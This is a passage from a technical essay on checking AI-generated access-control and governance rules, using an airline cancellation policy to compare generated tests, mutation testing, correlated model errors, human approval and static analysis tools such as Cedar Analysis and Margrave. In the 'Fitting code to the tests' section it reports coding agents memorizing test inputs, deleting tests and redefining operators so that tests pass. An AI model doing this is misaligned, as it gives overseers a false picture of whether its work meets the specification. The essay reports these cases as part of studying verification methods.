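| MutGen | 89.5% | 89.1% |

Wang and colleagues assume that the code is correct, and MutGen repairs tests on that assumption. If a test fails because it expected one value (such as "false") and the code returned another (such as "true"), MutGen instructs the model to change the expected value to the one the code returned.

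Suppose MutGen worked on the cancellation rule with the typo, and the model correctly wrote a test expecting "deny" for a confirmed request at 30 hours with no other ground. The test would fail, and the repair step would change the expected result to "allow". MutGen also replaces the programmer's comments, which sometimes mislead the model, with a summary that the model writes from the code. This replacement improved the mutation score more than any other component. But a comment reading "24-hour limit" might have been the only sign in the file that 48 was wrong.

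Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, also measured detection of real faults. Their system, AdverTest, alternates between an agent that writes tests and another that writes mutants to get past them. On 200 faults from Defects4J, AdverTest detected 66.63%, against 61.38% for HITS, the best earlier model-based method in the comparison, and 44.36% for EvoSuite. EvoSuite had the highest coverage of the three. On a second set of 47 faults, AdverTest detected 65.96% and HITS 61.70%, a difference of two faults.

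They also took the system apart, on 50 of the Defects4J faults and with a weaker model:

| Version of AdverTest | Faults detected |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 54% |
| Mutants from a rule-based tool instead of a model | 46% |
| Told that mutants had survived, but not which | 40% |
| Told only which lines the tests had not reached | 34% |
| No further rounds after the first suite | 26% |

Descriptions of specific surviving mutants helped more than coverage reports did. Each row covers only 50 faults, so the eight-point gap between the first two rows is a difference of four faults. As with MutGen, the agents worked from correct code, and Chang and colleagues used the faulty versions only afterwards, to score the finished suites. The gains therefore apply to protecting a rule that somebody has already checked.

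### Wrong solutions that passed the tests

Audits of coding benchmarks are closer to the situation of someone deciding whether to accept a rule from a model. In SWE-bench, a model has to resolve a real issue in an open-source project, and its patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the project's developers wrote. Several groups have since checked the patches that passed.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports two earlier checks. A manual review of 251 patches from one system, SWE-Agent with GPT-4, found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. In the other check, an average of 7.8% of passing patches from three other systems were wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 audit that added tests to the benchmark and found 345 patches that had wrongly passed.

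The largest audit, *SWE-ABS* (2026), strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened part of the benchmark. It first found the code that a correct patch affects and generated tests for the parts the old suite missed. It then generated plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and wrote tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had passed, or about one in five.

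Some of those rejections may be unfair. Before its main evaluation, *SWE-ABS* manually reviewed the new tests and corrected or removed those that required details of the reference solution that the task didn't. It found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks. An OpenAI audit, also covered in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, found similar problems in the benchmark itself, including tests for requirements that the issue never mentioned. A generated test for the cancellation rule could have the same flaw if it required a particular error message.

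Patches to large projects leave more room for error than a two-line rule does, so the rate of one in five doesn't apply to governance rules. However, developers who knew the code and its purpose wrote the tests in SWE-bench, while a model usually has less information about what an airline intends.

### Experiments on policy languages

The experiments above used Java and Python. The closest study of Cedar and Rego is *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It collected 228 public software projects that use Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA, which derives permissions from relationships such as ownership. One set of models wrote a policy for each project from its code, comments and documentation, and a different set wrote test cases from the same material.

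Mostofa and colleagues could not use the developers' own policies to determine the correct decisions, because 40.6% to 55.7% of those policies failed their language's official validator. They instead reviewed 390 of the generated test cases by hand and found 91.5% to 96.9% correct. At those rates, if errors were independent, a suite of 20 tests would have only a 17% to 53% chance of having every expected decision right.

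The generated policies agreed with the tests on 98.2% to 99.6% of cases for OpenFGA, 82.0% to 86.5% for Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% for Rego. The researchers caution that agreement alone doesn't establish correctness, because the policies and the tests come from the same material and may share errors. These figures also don't measure how many faulty policies the tests would catch, which Defects4J measures for Java.

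*Text2NGAC* (2026) did insert faults into policies, which were stored as a graph of permissions. It used eight kinds of change, such as deleting a permission, adding an unrelated one or swapping one operation for another, and created 30 mutants of each kind per dataset. It used these mutants to test the pipeline's own checker and found a gap that the developers had not noticed. They fixed the checker before measuring the reported detection rates, so those rates describe a checker that the mutants had already helped improve.

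Two other systems generate tests along with Rego code. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) derives its tests from the policy components it extracts from the prose, and runs them on the finished rule. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) adds a repair step much like MutGen's. If a test expects "allow" but leaves out a field that the generated rule checks, the system reads the required value from the rule and adds it to the test.

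This fixes tests that are merely incomplete, but it can also hide a fault in the rule. Suppose the generated cancellation rule wrongly requires insurance even for bookings less than a day old. A model writes a sensible test in which a confirmed customer cancels 10 hours after booking. The test doesn't mention insurance because it shouldn't matter. Because the rule checks for insurance, the repair step makes the customer insured. The test then passes, but the rule still refuses uninsured customers who cancel within the first day.

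## Experiments in which generated tests judge generated rules

Repairing a test to fit a rule can give both the same mistake, and so can deriving them from a common source. Tests written from a rule's code can repeat its faults, as earlier examples showed. Writing them from the policy text instead avoids copying typing errors from the code, but the tests may still repeat a misreading of the text.

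Here is how this works out for three errors in the cancellation rule, assuming the suite includes a request on which each fault would show:

| Error | Tests from the code | Tests from the policy, by the model that wrote the rule | Tests from the policy, by someone who reads it correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 typed for 24 | miss it | catch it | catch it |
| "Or" misread | miss it | miss it if the model misreads "or" again | catch it |
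| The policy forgets to mention confirmation | miss it | miss it | miss it |

How much a pass is worth depends on how often the tests repeat the rule's misreading. Suppose a model misreads the "or" in 10% of the rules it writes and in 10% of the test suites, and that a suite always fails when the two readings differ. Let *s* be the chance that a misread rule gets misread tests. Then the share of passing rules that are wrong is

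0.1*s* / (0.8 + 0.2*s*)

| Chance that a misread rule gets misread tests | Rules that pass | Passing rules that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (independent errors) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 92% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

If errors in the tests are independent of errors in the rules, passing lowers the chance of a misread rule from 10% to 1.2%. If the tests always repeat the misreading, every rule passes and the chance stays at 10%. A high pass rate can therefore be a sign that the tests share the rules' errors.

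### IBM's ToolGuards

IBM researchers built a pipeline in which a model writes both the rules and the tests. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, tried it on the airline policy from *τ-bench*. The rules are Python functions called ToolGuards, each of which runs before the agent calls a particular tool. The pipeline has four steps:

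1. A model links each statement in the policy to the tools it concerns. The statements about cancelling, for example, go to the tool that cancels a reservation.
2. The model writes examples of requests that comply with each statement and requests that violate it.
3. A model turns the examples into tests, inventing replies from any other tools the guard would consult.
4. A model writes the guard and revises it after each type error or failed test. It stops when all the tests pass or when it runs out of attempts.

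To score the guards, the researchers wrote 61 tests by hand for the six tools that change the airline's data. Guards written by GPT-4.1, the best of the four models tried, passed 82% of the tests on average when the model worked from the researchers' own mapping of policy to tools. When GPT-4o supplied the mapping, the average fell to 75%.

Fully generated guards failed about a quarter of the tests that people had written separately. Some of these guards may have failed their own generated tests too, because the loop can end without success. We therefore can't infer from the scores how often a guard that passes its generated tests is right.

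Generated tests are especially poor at exposing omissions. On average, GPT-4o found 77% of the policy passages that applied to a tool. A passage it missed had no examples, and therefore no tests or code, so the guard could pass its whole suite without enforcing that passage. GPT-4o also matched passages to tools less accurately in longer documents. When the researchers appended policies from an unrelated business, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.80 to 0.65.

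The pipeline also tests each statement separately, and a guard allows a call only if the functions for all of its statements succeed. Suppose a model gave each of the three grounds in the cancellation rule its own function. All three functions could pass their tests, but the guard would require all three grounds at once and allow 25 requests instead of 26,308.

The guards raised an agent's average success rate from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 tasks in which the customer asked for something the policy forbids. These tasks provide little evidence about whether the guards also block legitimate requests.

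Yu and colleagues object that this method provides assurance only about what the generated tests check. They also report that IBM later released the software and reference tests for the airline policy in *τ²-Bench*, but not the 61 tests used for the published scores.

Human review of the examples was optional in the paper, but the released version gives people a larger role. The package's documentation on PyPI, *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, says the developers deliberately separated the examples from code generation because a person needs to review what the model wrote. The reviewer might delete a wrong example before any code exists. Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, offers ToolGuards with one mode for generating guards and another for applying existing ones, according to its *Policies (Beta)* documentation.

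### Tests repaired to match the rule

Vatsal Gupta and Darshan Sreenivasamurthy of Apple built the Rego pipeline that adds missing values to its own tests. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, they ran it on 372 access control statements in plain English. They counted 50.3% of the results as correct, compared with 15.3% when they gave the same model each statement in a single prompt.

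"Correct" here means that the code compiled, satisfied a style checker, and passed a positive test (a request it should allow) and a negative test (one it should deny). Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy state that this is not full agreement with the policy's intended meaning. Most of the difference between the two methods came from how many statements they attempted. The single prompt produced code for 77 statements, while the pipeline accepted 206. On the 77 that both handled, the pipeline got 90.9% correct and the single prompt got 74.0%.

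The pipeline repairs negative tests as well as filling in positive ones. If a negative test's request meets all the generated rule's conditions for being allowed, the pipeline changes the request so that one condition fails.

Repairing negative tests to match the generated rule can hide a missing condition in that rule. Suppose the policy lets patients read only their own records, but the generated rule lets any patient read any record. A good negative test would have one patient ask for another's record. The faulty rule allows that request, so the repair step changes the request, perhaps by turning the patient into a visitor. The rule denies the visitor and the test passes, but the suite no longer contains the test that would have exposed the fault.

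The published results suggest that the tests do miss such conditions. Of the 77 rules from the single prompt, three lacked an ownership condition that the policy required, and four lacked a required condition on status, such as "pending". Even if some rules lacked both, at least four rules lacked a condition, but only three of the 77 failed their negative tests. If the check for missing conditions was accurate, at least one rule that was too permissive passed its negative tests.

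To catch this problem, the pipeline separately checks the rule against the original sentence. If the sentence contains a phrase such as "their own" and the rule has no ownership condition, the model has to correct the rule. With this check, all five ownership rules in the comparison had the condition. The check covers only ownership and status, so it wouldn't detect a wrong time limit in the cancellation rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to have separate models or people help write the tests, "to reduce the risk of correlated errors".

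### How often errors coincide

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined how reading faulty code affects the tests a model then writes. The researchers gave 11 models programming tasks from three benchmarks and counted a test as accurate if a correct solution passed it.

| What the model saw | Accurate tests | Faulty programs detected |
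| --- | --- | --- |
| Task description only | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 47.4% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% | 38.1% |

Giving the models faulty code lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points compared with giving them the description alone. On 41 functions from real projects, where the models had no description, tests written from faulty code detected 7.1% of the bugs, compared with 13.5% for tests written from the corrected code.

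The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones make fewer mistakes. However, Huang and colleagues found no strong link between how well a model wrote code and how well it resisted being misled. They also found that, on one benchmark, at least 96% of the inaccurate tests GPT-4 wrote when given the task description were wrong because of the expected result, not the input.

Hiding the code prevents this kind of copying, but two people or models can still misread the same text. The best-known evidence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities, working without contact with one another, each wrote their own version of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs were individually very reliable, but in a million random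 tests, two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the original entrance test of 200 random cases. In the million-case run that followed, 21 of those 48 failed at least once. The worst failed on about 1% of cases, and a program with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

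At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, while independent errors would have produced about 115 such inputs. Many agents mistakenly used the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked about the smallest circle that contains them. Another shared fault came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

Those programs produced 241 bits of output, so two of them could be wrong about an input in different ways. A governance rule only allows or denies, so if the rule and a test's expected decision are both wrong about a request, they must agree, and the test passes.

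Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 12 models on 224 programming problems. If two programs fail *Fᵢ* and *Fⱼ* of *T* tests independently, they should share about *FᵢFⱼ*/*T* failures, so two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share about 1.2. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this formula predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest and smallest permitted values, 71.8% did. The cancellation rule's 24-hour limit creates an edge case of this kind.

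Some of the overlap probably arises because certain inputs are hard for every model. It is still a problem for testers, because tests are most needed for requests that are hard for both the rule's author and the test's author.

Models also share errors when they interpret text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they agreed more often when they were wrong. In forecasting, a task less similar to reading policies, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77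 between the errors of models from three companies.

None of these studies measured *s* in the formula above, which is how often a model's tests repeat its own misreading of an access policy. But they all suggest that *s* is well above what it would be if the errors were independent.

### Fitting code to the tests

When a model can see the tests and keep revising its code until they pass, the code may still not follow the policy. An extreme case is the version of the cancellation rule that stores 16 tested requests with their answers and denies everything else.

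Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, review evidence that coding agents can pass tests without meeting the specification. In the SpecBench benchmark, agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but failed hidden tests that combined several features. Some of their programs contained memorized test inputs. The gap between visible and hidden results grew with the size of the code. The tests in ImpossibleBench contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by violating it. Some agents deleted tests, and others redefined operators so that the tests' comparisons would succeed.

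This doesn't always happen. In an experiment by Sion and April, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, five times each, from precise specifications. All 15 programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests. A short governance rule with a clear specification may be more like these services than like the large systems in SpecBench. A rule written from ambiguous prose is different, because the model has to choose an interpretation before it writes anything.

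Hidden tests are a good defense against memorized answers. The rule that stores 16 answers would fail a hidden test with a confirmed customer and a 10-hour-old booking, because it would wrongly deny the request. Sion and April propose giving the builder only individual counterexamples, without the test code, and limiting the number of rounds. Hidden tests can still be wrong, because they can contain the same misreading as the rule.

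### Separate authors and human approval

Sion and April also tested whether a separate verifier finds more faults than the model that wrote the code. They inserted 46 faults into reference versions of the three services, keeping each fault small enough that the code still passed the visible tests. The verifier could not see the builder's conversation or tests. It first wrote tests from the specification alone, then added more after reading the code.

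| Who wrote the tests | Inserted faults detected |
| --- | --- |
| The builder | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh conversation | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, a model from another company | 85.1% |

The fresh conversation did better on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. Most of the extra detections involved behavior that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. On one of the three services, the fresh conversation made no difference.

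Using a second company's model may still help. The study compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task. More importantly, the builder hadn't misread anything, so there was no shared misreading for another model to expose. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed when the programs came from a mix of models, and 24% when all five came from one model.

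Ron and colleagues found a larger benefit from voting, which reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131 in groups of three programs. But the worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a fault that two of the three programs share. For a governance rule, it may be more useful to have several models write the rule and show a person the requests on which their versions give different results. If one model misread the "or" in the cancellation rule and another didn't, their versions would differ on 26,283 requests, and one question to the airline would settle all of them.

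A verifier can also raise such questions directly. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one specification. When the same model started from the specification in a fresh conversation, it asked about two of these points in most runs. The builder never raised either point, and neither did a verifier that read the code from the start. The code had already settled both points, which may have made them harder to notice.

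A drawback of separate tests is that some are wrong. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests failed on the correct reference program. The rate is low, but a single wrong test can block a release. After the researchers corrected an error in their test runner, the tests from the fresh conversation still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases.

Someone therefore has to decide which expected decisions are right. Before anyone writes the software, Sion and April want a person to approve a list of what it must demonstrate. At ten seconds each, a person could check the expected decisions in the cancellation rule's 16-test suite in under three minutes. If the suite came from the misread "or", six of its tests would allow a cancellation the customer hadn't confirmed, and the airline's policy owner would probably notice.

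Human approval is the only one of these remedies that compares the tests with the airline's intent, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Sion and April's experiment didn't include the approval step, and they say a user study is still needed to find out whether their reports help people make better release decisions. Reviewers can also miss a single wrong number among many correct decisions, and they can only approve examples that someone has written.

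### Properties and metamorphic relations

A reviewer can check a few general statements more easily than a long list of cases. In property-based testing, someone states a property that must hold for every request, and a program generates many requests to look for an exception. For example, the cancellation rule must never allow an unconfirmed cancellation. This property determines the right decision for 35,044 requests. If the rule contains the misread "or", it will wrongly allow 75% of randomly chosen unconfirmed requests, so a few tests will almost certainly find the fault.

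A property may hold for many different rules, including wrong ones. For example, a rule that denies everything never allows an unconfirmed cancellation, so the airline would also need properties about what the rule must allow.

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, compares the results of two or more related inputs. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.234 but does know that sin(π − *x*) must equal sin *x*. For a governance rule, a metamorphic relation states how the decision may or must change when one fact about the request changes. The cancellation rule should satisfy these four:

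- **Confirmation:** withdrawing the confirmation from an allowed request makes the rule deny it.
- **Age:** making the booking older never turns a denial into an approval.
- **Grounds:** adding insurance or an airline cancellation never turns an approval into a denial.
- **Airline cancellation:** if the airline cancelled the flight, the age of the booking makes no difference.

The table shows which of them can expose the faults from earlier sections:

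| Fault | Relations that expose it |
| --- | --- |
| "Or" misread | confirmation |
| Special case at exactly 5,000 hours | age |
| Ages compared as text | age |
| Airline ground expires after 30 days | airline cancellation |
| "Or" read as "exactly one of" | age, grounds, airline cancellation |
| 48 typed for 24 | none |
| "Less than 24" for "at most 24" | none |

A tester still has to choose suitable pairs of requests, since the special case at 5,000 hours shows up only if the older booking in a pair is exactly 5,000 hours old. Because no one has to work out the expected decisions individually, a program can check millions of pairs, or every relevant pair for a rule this small.

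Sion and April recommend both methods, but their experiment didn't measure what either one contributed. The methods also don't remove the dependence problem. A model that has misread the "or" might write a relation in which confirmation makes no difference for insured customers, and the misread rule would satisfy it. But a policy owner is more likely to spot the mistake in that one-sentence relation than in a long test suite.

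The last two faults in the table go undetected because none of the relations includes the number 24. Ordinary boundary tests at 24 and 25 hours would catch both, as long as the number comes from the airline and not from the faulty code.

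## What code analysis finds without a test suite

The checks so far all run the rule on chosen requests. In code analysis, a program called an analyser examines the rule's text instead, and it can reach conclusions about requests nobody has tried.

An analyser can report a fault that isn't there (a false alarm) or miss a fault of the kind it looks for. It is sound if it never misses such a fault. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because an analyser that flags every rule is sound. A useful analyser also has to keep false alarms low.

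### Compilers, linters and schemas

A compiler rejects text that isn't valid in the language, such as the cancellation rule with a bracket missing. A linter flags valid but suspicious code. For example, if the programmer forgets to check confirmation, the fault affects 26,308 requests, and a linter can expose it by reporting that the function never uses its `confirmed` input.

Some linters also warn when "and" and "or" are combined without brackets, as they are in the misread rule. But a programmer who believes the misreading will put the brackets around `confirmed and age_hours <= 24`, which removes the warning without fixing the fault. Linters also can't detect that a number is wrong, such as 48 where it should be 24.

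Checks that search for text patterns can easily raise false alarms. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy searched the 77 Rego rules from their pipeline for a condition on the user's role, and the search flagged ten as having none. They attribute this to a search pattern that didn't recognise roles written as a set, such as "nurse or doctor".

A schema lists the fields a request can contain and their types. Checking a rule against its schema catches misspelled field names and mismatched types. Cedar can't apply `<=` to text, so its validator would reject a version of the cancellation rule that compares ages as text. It wouldn't detect an age supplied in days instead of hours, because both are whole numbers.

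### Rules that never or always apply

Some faults leave part of a policy with no effect, and an SMT solver can detect this. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source tool that turns Cedar policies into logical formulas and looks for four problems:

- a permit whose conditions contradict each other, so that it never allows anything
- a permit that adds nothing, because another permit already allows the same requests
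- a permit that a forbid overrides completely
- a kind of action that the policies always deny.

Suppose the airline writes the cancellation rule as three Cedar permits, one for each ground, each requiring confirmation. If the writer leaves the age condition out of the 24-hour permit, that permit allows every confirmed cancellation and makes the other two redundant. The tool would report those two, which would lead the writer to a fault that affects 8,736 requests. If the writer instead leaves confirmation out of the 24-hour permit, no permit becomes redundant and the tool would report nothing.

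An analyser can also check for conditions that are always true. Suppose a programmer converts 24 hours to seconds by mistake and compares `age_hours` with 86,400. No booking is older than 8,760 hours, so an analyser given that range can report that the comparison is always true. If the programmer converts to minutes instead, the limit becomes 1,440. Some bookings are older than that, so the analyser's check finds no problem, although the rule is wrong on 1,416 requests.

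Partial conflicts are harder to find. Suppose someone adds a policy that forbids cancelling any booking more than 24 hours old, intending only to restate the limit. The rule now allows 100 requests instead of 26,308, because the forbid partly overrides all three permits. But each permit still allows something, so the check for completely overridden permits finds nothing. Reporting every partial overlap would cause many false alarms, because people normally use forbids to make exceptions to permits.

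### Does every cancellation go through the rule?

Data-flow analysis traces how values move through a program. Combined with an analysis of the order in which steps can run, it can check that the booking system never cancels a flight before `may_cancel` has returned "true".

For example, the agent might also have a tool for changing flights, which cancels the old booking and makes a new one. If that tool doesn't call `may_cancel`, the agent can use it to cancel without confirmation. No test of the rule would reveal this, because the rule never runs. The same analysis can trace where the rule's facts come from, and might find that the program copies `confirmed` from the agent's own tool call when it should come from the customer's message.

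Agents make this analysis harder because the program often selects a tool by a name that the model writes at run time. An analyser that assumes the name could refer to any tool is sound, but may raise false alarms about tools the agent can't reach. An analyser that ignores such calls will miss faults. Routing every tool call through a gateway makes the analysis much easier.

### Symbolic execution

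A symbolic executor runs a rule on symbols instead of actual values. At each condition it follows both outcomes and records what must be true of the request on each path. A solver then finds a request that takes the path, or shows that none exists. The cancellation rule has five paths:

| What must be true of the request | Decision | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not confirmed | deny | 35,044 |
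| Confirmed, at most 24 hours old | allow | 100 |
| Confirmed, older, airline cancelled | allow | 17,472 |
| Confirmed, older, airline did not cancel, insured | allow | 8,736 |
| Confirmed, older, no other ground | deny | 8,736 |

This method is good at finding rare special cases. If the rule contains the extra condition `or age_hours == 5000`, it has a sixth path, and the solver immediately produces a request with an age of 5,000 hours. Random testing would probably miss that case.

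Someone still has to recognise that the decision on the sixth path is wrong. The typo is harder to spot because it adds no path and only changes 24 to 48 in the description of existing paths.

A tester can also give the executor a property, such as "never allow an unconfirmed cancellation". With the misread "or", the executor would then find an insured customer who hasn't confirmed. If the tester supplies a full specification instead of a single property, this search becomes a form of formal verification.

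Longer programs can have too many paths for a tool to follow, and a tool that stops early is no longer sound. Thirty independent yes-or-no checks in a row produce over a billion paths, and a loop can produce an unlimited number.

### Why no analyser can answer every question

Suppose an analyser could take any rule written in Python and always say correctly whether it ever allows an unconfirmed cancellation. Someone could then put any program inside a rule:

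```python
def may_cancel(confirmed, age_hours, airline_cancelled, insured):
    run(program)
    return True
```

This rule allows unconfirmed cancellations if the program eventually finishes, and never allows anything if the program runs forever. The analyser's answer would therefore show whether the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the analyser can't exist.

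Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a more general result, now called Rice's theorem. No general method can decide whether a program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem only rules out methods that must work for every program, and Rice notes that special methods exist for particular cases. An analyser can therefore be right about the cancellation rule, even though none can be right about every rule that Python can express.

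Rice also showed that the problem remains even for functions that always finish. Suppose a rule reads a customer's reason for cancelling, which can be any length, and allows the request if a given program finishes within as many steps as the text has letters. The rule always reaches a decision, but whether it ever allows a request depends on whether the program finishes. The cancellation rule avoids this problem because an analyser can try all 70,088 possible requests.

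Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) gives conservative approximation and restricted systems as practical responses to undecidability. An analyser that approximates may return "maybe", and people have to examine those cases. A restricted language leaves out the features that cause undecidability.

Cedar takes the second approach and has no loops. CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes the language as balanced so that its translation into logic is sound, complete and decidable. According to AWS, if the analysis confirms a property, the property holds for every request, and if it reports a violation, at least one request really violates the property. This guarantee covers only the questions the tool can express.

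The guarantee also requires the analyser to be correct. Torlak warns in *SymCert* (2026) that small mistakes in translating policies into formulas can silently break the guarantee and are hard to catch by testing. AWS therefore wrote the translator in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, and proved the translation correct.

### Four failures that compile

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* lists four failures in generated rules that syntax checks and compilation can't detect: an omitted deny rule, a dropped condition, a role used in place of a particular person, and an undefined result that the system treats as permission.

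A stronger analysis can find the undefined result. In Rego, a rule without a default value returns nothing when its conditions fail. If the cancellation rule lacked a default and the booking system blocked only an explicit "false", all 43,780 requests that should be denied would go through. An analyser can find this gap without any information about the airline, because every rule should give every request a decision. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) calls a policy complete if it applies to all requests. Cedar prevents the problem by denying any request that no permit policy allows.

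Analysis can find only part of the omitted-deny problem. A model given a sentence that prohibits something may write only a line that makes "not allowed" the default. That file allows nothing on its own, but if another policy permits the action, there is no deny rule to override that permission. An analyser can report that the file has no deny rule, but establishing that it needs one requires the original sentence.

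Code analysis can't find the other two failures without a statement of intent. If a policy requires "the assigned nurse" but the rule accepts any nurse, the rule might still be right for another hospital. The same is true of a rule with a dropped condition, although an unused field sometimes reveals the omission.

Some tools infer the intent from other permissions. Shen describes Bazz, which compares people in the same group and flags anyone whose access differs from the others'. An analyser could similarly flag the airline's cancellation tool if every other booking tool checked confirmation. The analyser would raise a false alarm if the airline wanted that exception, and it would miss the omission if no tool checked confirmation.

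Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy counted some of these failures when they compared their pipeline with a single prompt. All 77 rules from the single prompt compiled, and 65 passed the linter.

| What the rule needed | Cases | Present with the single prompt | Present with the pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An active deny rule | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| An ownership condition | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| A status condition | 9 | 5 | 9 |

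These samples are tiny. Even if the ownership cases were a random sample, five successes out of five would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The safety checks reportedly reduced these failures to zero on this dataset, but one of the eight deny policies still lacked its deny rule. The undefined result didn't occur in the single-prompt rules, probably because the prompt asked for a default of "deny".

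### What "formally verified" means in one Cedar pipeline

Mondl and colleagues describe the Cedar policies that their pipeline generates from agents' instructions as "formally verified". Gemini 3 Pro writes the policies, and two critics check them. The "hard critic" uses Cedar's own tools to find syntax errors, schema mismatches, vacuous policies and conflicts between rules. The "soft critic" uses two model calls to assess whether the policies agree with the original text.

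Only the hard critic's checks establish anything with certainty. A Cedar version of the cancellation rule with the misread "or" would pass all four, so agreement with the airline's policy would depend entirely on the model's judgment.

Mondl and colleagues evaluated the policies by replaying recordings of agents working with medical records. Some recordings came from an earlier project that had already applied its own 23 hand-coded rules. That project counted no remaining unsafe runs among its 300 ordinary tasks, but the Cedar policies blocked 167 of the 300. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to the Cedar policies' broader coverage of the written policy.

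A block rate counts denials without showing whether they were right. In 86 of those 300 runs, the agent tried to write to a patient's record, and the Cedar policies blocked 85. A policy that forbade every write would have blocked all 86. Many of the blocks may be justified, because the written policy requires the user to confirm each write and the agents may not have gotten confirmation. To find out, someone would have to work out the right decision for each attempted write.

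The published Cedar rules have several problems that the hard critic's checks can't resolve. The base policy permits everything, and the other rules forbid particular actions. This removes Cedar's usual protection against omissions, because the agent can do anything the model failed to forbid.

Two of the rules also combine badly. One forbids a "stat" (immediate) priority on an order unless the user has asked for urgency. The other, copied from the benchmark's software, forbids every priority except "stat". If the user hasn't asked for urgency, an order can therefore succeed only if the agent leaves the priority blank. Neither rule is vacuous, and because both only forbid things, they don't contradict each other.

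Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so ordinary code must work out some facts and pass them to the rules. To decide whether the user asked for urgency, the code searches the user's messages for expressions such as "rush" and "right away". A message saying "no rush" might count as urgent, and no analysis of the Cedar rules would reveal that error.

### Comparing two versions of a rule

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) introduces Margrave, a tool that lists the requests whose decisions differ between two versions of a policy. The paper gives the example of a company that finds sensitive data on its public website. An administrator quickly changes the access policy and the data disappears, but nobody knows what else the change affected.

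Margrave turns each version of a policy into a decision diagram, which applies yes-or-no tests to a request in a fixed order to reach a decision. It then combines the two diagrams into one whose endpoints show both decisions, such as "deny before, permit now". Computing the comparison took two milliseconds for a conference-management policy with 50 yes-or-no variables.

In the main Margrave example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the new policy permits and the old one didn't. Four involve students' final grades, which only faculty should assign, so a careful reviewer would notice the mistake without having written any formal property.

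Another fault is harder to see in the list. The university lets relatives of faculty take courses, so a professor married to another professor could both assign and receive grades. The list shows only that some changes involve people with both roles, and the reviewer has to infer the fault from that.

The 2005 version of Margrave didn't handle complex conditions, but SMT solvers can compare policies that contain numbers. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method. The solver looks for requests that satisfy

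*old* ∧ ¬*new* (allowed before, denied now)

and

¬*old* ∧ *new* (denied before, allowed now)

Counting the solutions shows how much each version allows that the other doesn't. Here is what a reviewer might see after three edits to the cancellation rule:

| Edit | Requests that change | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct 48 to 24 | 24 | Confirmed, no other ground, 25 to 48 hours old: now denied |
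| Remove the brackets | 26,283 | Unconfirmed, and insured or cancelled by the airline: now allowed |
| Forbid cancelling after 24 hours | 26,208 | Confirmed, over 24 hours old, and insured or cancelled by the airline: now denied |

Reading one of these descriptions is much easier than working out the effect of an edit from the code. A programmer who thought the brackets were unnecessary would probably stop on seeing 26,283 changed decisions.

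When an edit is meant only to tidy the code, the list should be empty, so the old version serves as the oracle. In AWS's example, a developer splits a photo-sharing policy into three shorter ones. The new version's rule against viewing private files also stops owners from viewing their own private photos, although the two versions look equivalent. AWS's tool reports that the new version is less permissive. After the developer rewrites the rule as an exception, the tool proves that both versions allow the same requests.

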